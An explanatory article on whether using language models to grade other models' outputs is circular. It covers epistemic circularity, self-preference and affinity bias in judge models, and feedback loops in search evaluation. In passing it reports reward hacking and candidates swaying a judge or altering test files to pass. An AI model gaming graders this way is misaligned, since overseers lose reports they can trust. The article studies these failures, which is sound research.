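# Is it circular for AI systems to grade AI outputs, and when does a fixed ground truth remove the problem?

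## The objection, and two kinds of grader

Automated grading uses a program to decide whether an AI system's output is right, or how good it is. Developers grade outputs to compare systems, to choose among several answers to one question and to train new models, and they need far more grades than people could supply. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work, since they can read an answer and return a score. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes such judges as cheap, scalable proxies for human raters and lists proposed uses well beyond testing models, including refereeing scientific papers, marking student assignments, moderating hate speech and assessing job applicants.

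The candidate is the system under test, and a judge model is a language model that grades the candidate's outputs. The ground truth is the correct verdict on an output, regardless of what the candidate or any judge model returns. A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output and a false rejection when it fails a right one.

A standing objection holds that grading by judge models is circular. People who distrust a language model's answers hand them to another language model, then treat its approval as a reason for trust. As an argument with numbered steps, the objection runs like this:

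1. A verdict gives a reason to believe an output only if there is some reason to trust the grader.
2. The grader is a language model, as the candidate is, so any ground for doubting the candidate is also a ground for doubting the grader.
3. The two models learned from much the same text by much the same methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Developers train and select candidates on the grader's verdicts, so candidates come to produce whatever the grader passes.
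5. Therefore a pass from the grader adds nothing to the candidate's own claim to be right.

Step 1 needs little defence. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are separate claims, but they are easy to confuse because all three can be true of the same grader.

Step 2 is the epistemic claim that a verdict is only as good as the kind of system that issues it, which is the very thing in doubt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the assumptions behind LLM judges, makes the more cautious claim that a model's performance on a task may affect its content validity as a judge of that task. Content validity is the extent to which an instrument covers what it is supposed to measure. The paper also warns that judge models have high face validity, because their output tends to look coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. But a model that does a task poorly may still be able to check it. For example,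 a model that cannot find the factors of 8,051 may have no trouble checking a proposed answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

Step 3 is a statistical claim about error correlation, the degree to which two models make the same mistakes on the same items. A researcher with enough known answers can measure it. Two language models might err on quite different questions, and step 3 would then be false of them even though they are the same kind of system. Conversely, two hand-written programs that use the same faulty formula will fail together, though neither contains a trained model.

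Step 4 is a causal claim about how verdicts affect later outputs. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents MADE, a system that uses a judge model's assessments to select among candidate solutions to tasks that lack a conventional metric. MADE breaks the task into explicit requirements to make the judge more reliable. The paper also reports biases in LLM judges that show why this is needed, such as a preference for longer outputs. If a judge overrates length and its scores decide which candidates survive, the survivors will be long, whatever their other merits. But step 4 does not require the grader to be a language model. A system in training can also raise its score on an ordinary software test without doing the intended task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

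### Fitted parameters and stated rules

The epistemic claim turns on what sort of thing the grader is. A learned grader is a function with fitted parameters,

verdict = G(x, y; θ),

where x is the task, y is the candidate's output and θ is a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the function behaved well on its training data. Nobody wrote down the rule that G follows. Other training data would have produced another θ, and perhaps another verdict on the same answer. A computed grader has no such list:

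verdict = C(x, y).

A computed grader's verdict follows from a stated rule and the submitted output. A grader for multiplication problems, for example, multiplies the two whole numbers and passes the proposed product only if the results agree. Proof checkers, which examine every step of a formal proof, and programs that run a suite of software tests are also computed graders.

The two kinds of grader differ in how someone who doubts a verdict can check it. They can read the rule in C and redo the calculation, but they can test G only by comparing its verdicts with something else. Repeatability does not distinguish the two, because a judge model with random sampling switched off can also return the same verdict each time.

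A written rubric does not turn a learned grader into a computed one either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of OpenAI's proposed framework for detecting political bias in its chatbot, ChatGPT. A judge model receives a detailed rubric, flags problems such as personal political expression, asymmetric coverage or invalidating the user's viewpoint, and assigns a bias score. Although OpenAI fixed the rubric's wording, the judge model still has to apply one reading of "asymmetric", and that reading comes from θ.

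Computed graders can also be wrong. The programmer may have made a mistake, or someone may have chosen the wrong rule, and a pass means only that the output satisfies the rule as programmed. Many graders combine a model with a program. For example, a model may extract the final answer from a page of working, and a program then compares it with a reference answer, which a person or a model has supplied as correct.

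Suppose a candidate answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets 80 right. A judge model that shares all the candidate's mistakes passes all 100 answers, so anyone who sees only the judge's report will conclude that the candidate made no mistakes. A program that computes the answers correctly passes only the 80 right ones.

The value of a pass depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of the candidate's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

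P(right, given a pass) = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

For the judge that shares every mistake, *s* and *f* are both 1, and the result is 0.8. This was the candidate's accuracy before grading, so the pass has added nothing, as step 5 claims. For the program, *f* is 0 and the result is 1. A judge that shares half the mistakes passes 90 answers, of which about 89% are right. Statistical circularity is therefore a matter of degree, and it is complete only when a grader passes wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

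The same arithmetic shows that a judge can be useful without being better than the candidate. Suppose a judge model answers each question itself, also gets 80 in 100 right, and passes an answer only if it matches its own. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent of the candidate's and that the two never give the same wrong answer. On average, it passes 64 of the candidate's 80 right answers, wrongly rejects the other 16, and passes none of the wrong ones. A pass from this judge is therefore excellent evidence that the answer is right, even though the judge is as fallible as the one that passed everything.

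Selection changes the figures again. If only one of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem is right, and a judge passes that attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong attempts get through. A passing attempt then has roughly a 2% chance of being right. Training on the verdicts can make this worse, because it pushes the candidate towards the kind of wrong answer the judge passes, which raises *f*.

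### Epistemic circularity and the fuel gauge

The epistemic claim has a longer history than the other two. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could justify the belief that sense perception is reliable. The natural method is to build a track record by gathering many perceptual beliefs and counting how many were true. But to check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, somebody has to look, which relies on perception again. The same is true if a camera is used, since somebody then has to look at the photograph.

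This argument is not logically circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is, because its premises do not include the reliability of the senses. But nobody can accept those premises without relying on the senses in practice, a predicament Alston called epistemic circularity. He held that if people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first proving that perception is reliable, then the premises can be justified and can support the conclusion. The argument still cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will not grant the premises.

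Alston later stressed that arguments of this form do not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, a further limit that Lynch and Silva (2016) take up in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his comparison with crystal-ball gazing. One could equally say that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own track record can show that it is.

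The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no evidence either way. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and, on that basis alone, believes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was correct this time. After doing this many times, she has a record in which the gauge was always correct, and she infers that it is reliable. Briesen points out in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* that she never checked the gauge independently, for instance by comparing it with a dipstick. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, treats the case as one of "no-lose epistemology". The phrase fits because no reading could have counted against the gauge.

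Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps looks reliable on its own, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Philosophers still disagree about the remedy. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a "No-Feedback" constraint on inductive reasoning, which Roxanne's last step violates, while *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a blanket ban on such reasoning is unwarranted and defends more modest restrictions. Both accounts would allow Roxanne to check her gauge against a dipstick.

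Lynch and Silva call an argument for a source's reliability epistemically circular for a person when that person believes at least one premise through the source itself and would not otherwise have had justification for it. A developer who has a model grade its own answers, and infers from the passes that the model is accurate, comes close to Roxanne's position. The likeness is imperfect because a model can fail its own answer on a second reading, while a gauge's reading always matches itself. Still, researchers have found that judge models tend to favour their own outputs. A developer who uses a different model as judge does not fit the definition, but still faces the ordinary question of whether the second model grades accurately and how far its mistakes coincide with the first one's.

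Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability has to use premises from that same source. Perception is plausibly basic in this sense, but a judge model is not, at least where people can work out some of the answers without it.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, defend a much stronger thesis, that neither a better model nor calibration of the judge can remove the circularity. They study agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results. Common agent frameworks record every tool result as an observation, whether the tool queried a database or only asked another language model. In one of their examples, an agent consults a "risk assessor", which is a second model, receives the reply "High risk", and adds this guess to its context as though it had observed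 a fact. They call this semantic laundering, which means that a weakly supported claim gains high standing by crossing a trusted interface, without any relevant inference.

Their formal apparatus begins with warrant. The warrant of a proposition is a pair ⟨O, I⟩, where O is a set of observations and I is the set of admissible inference rules that lead from them to the proposition. A step raises warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. Their theorem of "inevitable self-licensing" then makes three assumptions about the architecture:

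- Outputs of the agent and of its tools belong to one type of proposition, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
- The system accepts tool results as observations without regard to the kind of tool.
- Propositions that a language model generated can influence the standing that the system assigns to a proposition (assertive, conditional or refusal).

In the proof sketch, the agent generates a proposition p₁, and a second model, wrapped in a tool, generates p₂ in response. The second assumption counts p₂ as an observation, and the third lets it help determine the standing of p₁. One product of a generative process is therefore used to support another product of the same process. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that judging by LLM is structurally unsound whenever judge and agent share a space of propositions in this way. They add that a stronger judge would not fix the problem, because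 even an ideal language model generates propositions and does not observe the world.

They acknowledge that their assumptions are not logically necessary, that they make no empirical claim about model quality, and that an architecture escapes the theorem if it labels its tools by kind and keeps generated propositions out of the observations. Their labels resemble the division between learned and computed graders. A "generator", such as an LLM, produces new propositions, while a "computation" only transforms existing observations by a deterministic procedure. A third label, "observer", covers sensors and database queries. Read this way, the theorem is a sound criticism of software that doesn't track where a claim came from.

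The objection is weaker as an argument against judge models in general. It uses a broader definition of circularity than Alston's, because it counts p₁ as circular when its grounds include another proposition of the same type, even if they don't include p₁ itself. By that standard, a second doctor's opinion would be circular because both doctors give opinions.

The more important reply is that people can test a judge on answers whose correctness they have established without it. Suppose they assemble 500 such answers, 400 right and 100 wrong, and the judge passes 388 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Then *s* is 0.97 and *f* is 0.15, and for a candidate that is right 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to about 96%. The 500 comparisons are new observations, so they can add warrant by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition.

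A defender of the theorem could answer that the comparisons concern past answers, while each new verdict is still a generated proposition. The same is true of a thermometer, since no past comparison covers its next reading. Romanchuk and Bondar count sensors as observers, although they also hold that all of an agent's access to the world is mediated. People trust a sensor largely because someone once compared it with a known standard, and it is hard to see why such a record should support the thermometer and not the judge.

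However, this reply only works for tasks with known answers, and some tasks have none. The answers being graded must also resemble those used to test the judge, which stops being true once developers start training the candidate against the judge. Statistical methods can correct a judge's scores using a sample of known answers, but they have the same two requirements.

### Four questions to ask of a grader

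Whether the objection succeeds thus depends on the particular grader and its use, and the answers to four questions largely decide it.

1. **Which part of the verdict comes from a trained model?** It may be the whole judgement, or only the step that extracts an answer from the text, or the reference answer against which a program makes its comparison.
2. **Who fixed the standard?** A person may have written the rubric, the tests or the statement of the theorem. If the candidate or a close relative of it wrote them, one mistake can sit on both sides of the comparison, even where a program does the comparing.
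3. **Can the candidate influence the grader?** Training and selection on the verdicts are the slow routes. A candidate may also write text that sways a judge model as it reads, or alter the files that a testing program runs.
4. **Does the score measure what people want to know?** This is the problem of content validity again, and it arises for computed graders as much as for learned ones. A test suite that never tries an empty input will pass a program that crashes on one.

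## Language models judging work they produced or helped to select

The circularity objection looks strongest when a model grades its own answers. The specific worry is self-preference, where a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers more wins than human raters did, but they had too little data to settle whether the bias existed. Later researchers gathered far more data and still disagree, mainly because self-preference is hard to separate from other things that look like it.

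### Separating bias from quality

A model's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons its answers win, cannot reveal self-preference on its own, since a model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Surface* that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins when it compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama judged the same pairs and gave Qwen only 50.0%, so by these figures Qwen seems slightly biased. But a panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

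The remedy in *Beyond the Surface* is to subtract a "gold judgment", an estimate of what an unbiased judge would have decided. Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's own answer and its rival's, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). The measure of self-preference is the average difference over all instructions:

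DBG = E[σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)].

In practice this is one win rate minus another. For Qwen it is 52.3% − 54.5%, or −2.2 percentage points.

The gold judgment itself came from a panel of three judge models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues compared the panel's judgments with those of human annotators on 100 instructions, each answered by two Llama models of different sizes. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons according to the panel and 63% according to the annotators. The panel and the annotators agreed on the winner in 74 of the 100 cases, so the panel is much better at estimating an overall win rate than at picking the winner of a single comparison.

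By this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen models of several sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a test set of everyday instructions. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that people should use larger models as judges.

They also found that some of the preference was due to wording. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

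However, the formula doesn't account for incompetent judges. Suppose a very small model's answers deserve to beat a large model's only 8% of the time, and the small model judges so poorly that it picks winners at random. It gives itself 50% of the wins and gets a DBG score of 42 points, although it has no preference for its own work.

### Questions that the judge got wrong

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test for this. They looked only at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival, and recorded the probability again. Self-preference is the difference between the two:

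Δ = *s*(own answer, rival) − *s*(another model's answer, rival),

where *s* is the probability of a vote for the first answer in the brackets. If a judge votes for bad answers because the question is too hard for it, the authorship of the bad answer should make no difference, and Δ should be about zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to reruns of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. One of the four was *Beyond the Surface*, whose released answers they judged again. Its trend by model size turned round:

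| Qwen2.5-Instruct judge (parameters) | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model chose its own answer about half the time when that answer was worse, and it chose other models' worse answers just as often. The largest model made far fewer of these errors, but authorship accounts for more than half of those it did make. Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues can therefore both be right about model size, because DBG measures all of a judge's error in its own favour, while Δ measures only the part that depends on who wrote the answer. A developer choosing between these judges should still prefer the largest, with 32 billion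 parameters, because it picks the worse answer less than half as often.

The results also varied by task. On competition mathematics, where a program compared final answers with a key, the average effect almost vanished. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, several models still showed a clear self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers, though that figure comes from only 58 questions.

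One weakness of the method is that two answers can both lose to the same rival without being equally bad, especially on open-ended tasks. When Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers more strictly, such as by requiring the same wrong answer or a model of similar overall accuracy, the results were consistent with the main ones but noisier. For the open-ended tasks, they also relied on other models to decide which answer was worse, as the earlier studies had.

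The votes covered by the 89.6% figure still went to the worse answer, and the judges cast them on questions they had failed themselves, so the figure does not show that judge models are reliable. This result is close to the prediction in step 2 of the objection, that grounds for doubting the candidate are also grounds for doubting the grader. The test does rule out the explanation that the judge favours the answers because they are its own.

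### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that quality cannot explain the judge's choice. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale.

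Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against other models' equally good ones, twice per pair, with the order swapped the second time. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times. A second figure, ρ₀, comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. Yang and colleagues designate one of the two answers as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times. The self-preference score is

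β = ρ − ρ₀.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a β of −0.229, so it tended to favour other models' work. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three had a β close to zero.

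A model can have a bias score near zero and still be a poor judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a β of −0.001, but ρ and ρ₀ were both under 1% because it almost never chose the same answer when the order changed. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested each model on pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, where the better answer should be obvious. Seven of the 20 models chose correctly less than 80% of the time. The 13 models that passed could still be biased in either direction. Six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

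Self-preference varied with how the question was asked. Yang and colleagues asked four of the most biased models to choose the better answer on each of the five criteria separately, then took the majority choice. This reduced β by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that are easily swayed by the order of the answers. It does not remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues claim it does. By their definition, each outside pair counts twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline must therefore equal half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its reason for preferring that answer. As a result, a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will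 get a positive β even if it has no particular preference for its own work.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's name cannot help if the judge is responding to the text. It may not matter much to someone running a leaderboard, since the judge's own model gets a higher score either way.

The standard of "equal quality" is also open to doubt because two models set it. Their scores for the same answers had a rank correlation of 0.66. Three human experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

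### Eight judges of medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They took 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical information platform. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The same eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without the authors' names and in random order. For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

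*D* = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it).

A *D* of +1 means the judge placed its own answer one position closer to first than the other judges did. The average was +1.22, and all eight judges had positive scores, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The full study also included several variations and 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, for a total of 13,760 judgments. The effect was smaller in the consultations, between +0.53 and +0.62.

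For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the name of its model. The effect fell slightly, by 0.094 positions, from +1.24 to +1.15, though it should have grown if judges favoured their own work because they recognised the name. This suggests that concealing authorship, an obvious safeguard, achieves almost nothing. The judges probably respond to something in the answers themselves, such as style or habits of reasoning, which fits what Chen and colleagues found when they had answers rewritten. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, with an effect of +1.26 on 100 questions.

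The study again shows that a raw win rate is poor evidence of whether a model favors its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them close to first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, yet still placed them higher than the other judges did.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so nobody can yet say whether a given judge was right about its own answer and the other seven judges were wrong. But the eight judges cannot all be right about their own answers, because the ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, and the win rates in the paper imply that the judges ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

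Incompetence could explain some of this, as it did in the small Qwen models that Roytburg and colleagues tested. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average, so a model whose answers belong near seventh place would get a *D* of about +2.5. The positive scores of the two Qwen judges, whose answers came last, may have arisen this way. But incompetence doesn't explain the +2.94 that Ansari and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges ranked its answers at about 4.7 and random ranking would therefore give it a *D* of only 0.2.

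Every judge favoured itself in the study by Ansari and colleagues, but nine of the 20 models in the study by Yang and colleagues did the opposite. The two studies share no models, and one used everyday instructions while the other used clinical questions. They also measure self-preference differently. Yang and colleagues count only near-ties, and only when the judge picks its own answer in both orders. Ansari and colleagues count every difference between a judge's ranking and the other judges' rankings, even when the answers are of very unequal quality. Neither study varied these features separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

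Even within the medical study, whether a model appears to favor its own answers can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own, but still ranks its own near the top.

### Search engines that contain the judge

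A judge model can also influence work it did not write, by helping to select it. Search is the best-studied example. Researchers usually compare search systems by having people label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query and checking how high each system ranks the relevant ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run such evaluations for decades under the name TREC. Trained assessors produce the labels, which is slow and expensive.

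*UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant each passage in a set is to a query. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tried it on 77 sets of results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC. The tool's grades ranked the systems in nearly the same order as human grades did, although the human assessors were stricter. The researchers concluded that the tool could replace human assessors for comparing systems.

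Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that such a validation undermines itself once people act on it. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers find that a judge model agrees with human assessors about the systems of the day, and accept it as a substitute for them.
2. Developers put the same kind of judge inside their systems, for example to reorder search results or to filter training data. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve.
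3. The systems under evaluation now share a signal with the judge, so its scores partly measure how closely a system follows the judge.
4. A system that follows the judge closely can overtake one that serves people better. Other developers copy the winner, and the next evaluation contains even more systems of this kind.

The error in this loop is to assume that the researchers' validation in step 1 also applies to systems built later. Step 2 brings real gains, and no one has to cheat for this error to occur.

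Dietz uses BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, to illustrate the problem. If an evaluator defines the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score whatever those documents are. A rival system that replaces five of them with five that readers find more useful gets only 15 out of 20. These scores don't show that BM25 is better, and an evaluator who uses one judge model both to order the results and to label them has much the same problem.

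Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated the loop with real TREC submissions in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, and Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) analysed the same kind of simulation in more detail in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They reordered each of the 60 best systems' results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the reordered results once with human labels and once with UMBRELA's.

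The score, called NDCG, adds up the relevance grades of a system's results with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total for an ideal ordering, so 1 is perfect. To compare the two resulting leaderboards they used Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = 1 − 2*d*,

where *d* is the share of pairs of systems that the two leaderboards put in opposite order.

The reordering improved the systems by human assessment, as expected from step 2, but made UMBRELA less useful as an evaluator. On the original systems, τ between the human and UMBRELA leaderboards was 0.84, meaning they ordered 8% of pairs differently. After the reordering, τ fell to 0.63 and the disagreement rose to 18%. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.44, a disagreement on 28% of pairs. The top of a leaderboard matters most because a new method has to beat the best existing ones. Twelve systems had nearly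 perfect scores, above 0.95, with UMBRELA's labels, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

The simulation is an extreme case, because each system had access to the labels that later scored it. A developer would normally have only a similar judge, with a different model or prompt. Some of the fall in τ may also be due to the reordering making the systems more alike, rather than to circularity. Any imperfect judge is more likely to misrank similar systems. However, this similarity cannot explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.72.

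The original data also include a real example, a system submitted to TREC that already contained a judge model. The system scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.63 with human labels.

### The judge as a ceiling

Ian Soboroff, an information retrieval researcher, makes a related argument that applies even if no one copies the judge. In a passage that Dietz and colleagues quote, he warns that treating a language model's labels as the truth limits the evaluation by "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". Suppose a judge labels 100 passages and gets 90 right. A system that classifies all 100 correctly will agree with the judge on 90 and score 90%, while a copy of the judge will score 100%. The evaluation therefore ranks the worse system first and cannot show that any system is better than the judge.

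In Dietz's version of the argument, a judge can tell systems apart only by features it knows enough to recognise. As systems get better at supplying those features, their scores bunch together at the top, and the judge can no longer separate a good system from an excellent one. Dietz treats this as a hypothesis that could be tested by checking whether a judge can still distinguish the best systems after their developers have used judge models to improve them.

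Human labels impose a ceiling too, because an assessor who mislabels ten passages in 100 will also penalise a perfect system. This is a reason to use several assessors. But relevance in search means usefulness to people, so human labels are at least the right kind of evidence. Developers also cannot build a human assessor into their product, as they can a language model judge.

A judge that works from its own knowledge is also more limited than one that has something better to check against. A judge given a list of facts that a person has compiled for each query may be able to grade an answer it could not have written. Dietz recommends such lists, provided a language model could not guess their contents from the query.

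Dietz and colleagues describe another way of avoiding the difficulty, used by the design company Canva. A language model first generates a document, then a query that someone might write to find it again. The right answer is therefore fixed before any search, and nobody needs to judge relevance afterwards. The model still determines what the test contains, so Canva also compares the results with later experiments on real users.

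Dietz argues in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* that if evaluators try to protect the judge by varying its prompt, keeping its labels secret or using a panel of different models, developers can build the same measures into their systems and train against them. Human judgment is the exception in this account because it stays outside the system.

That overstates the difference a little, since developers also train systems on people's past ratings, and old human labels can leak into training data. But developers cannot build in a person's new judgment of the results a system has just produced. Dietz therefore asks for new human labels in every round of evaluation, and treats earlier agreement between the judge and human assessors as valid only for the systems on which researchers measured it.

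### A standard from outside the judge

Researchers found each of these biases by comparing the judge with an outside standard, because a judge's verdicts on its own work could not have exposed them. Chen and colleagues used three other models and a sample of human opinions, while Yang and colleagues used two models and three experts. Roytburg and colleagues had answer keys and test results for some tasks, Ansari and colleagues used the other seven judges, and the search researchers had human labels.

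A comparison also can't detect a fault that the judge shares with the standard. In the medical study, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 positions better. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, or the judges may reward length itself. If all eight judges overrate length equally, the error disappears when one judge's rank is subtracted from the others'. Only a standard from outside the group, such as the unfinished review by physicians, could reveal it.

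## Panels of different models as judges

A developer worried about self-preference can have models from other companies grade the outputs, then combine their verdicts, usually by averaging scores or taking a majority vote. The argument for this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a larger group's majority verdict is more likely to be right. A panel of judge models therefore answers step 3 of the objection only if models from different companies err independently, which researchers can check on questions with known answers.

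### Why plain agreement misleads

Accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent, so the agreement rate by itself doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently. They are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy agree on only 50%.

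A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Let *o* be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let *e* be the share one would expect from independent models with the same accuracies. Then

*k* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If two models overlap on 82% of questions, *k* is 0 when both are 90% accurate and 0.64 when both are 50% accurate. For two equally accurate models, *k* equals *r*, the ordinary correlation coefficient between their errors.

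On a multiple-choice question, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, because they chose different wrong options. Error consistency counts this as overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA, which has the same form but a stricter *o*. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would pick the same option. The expected overlap changes too. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and every question has *m* options, then

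*e* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*m* − 1).

The second term is the chance that two independent models would land on the same wrong option.

### Mistakes shared across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

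Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to find out which pairs of models agreed most. In the first dataset, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the second dataset, having the same developer added about 7 points, and the same difference in accuracy added about 5.

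Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the cause is still unknown.

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This remained true after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

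Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference will also be lenient towards models that share its mistakes, because it marks as correct the wrong answers it would have given. Excluding only the judge's own model from a leaderboard therefore removes only the most extreme case of this leniency.

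### A test on forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how closely the forecasting errors of different models correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, an average of 0.77. The average hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on crowds.

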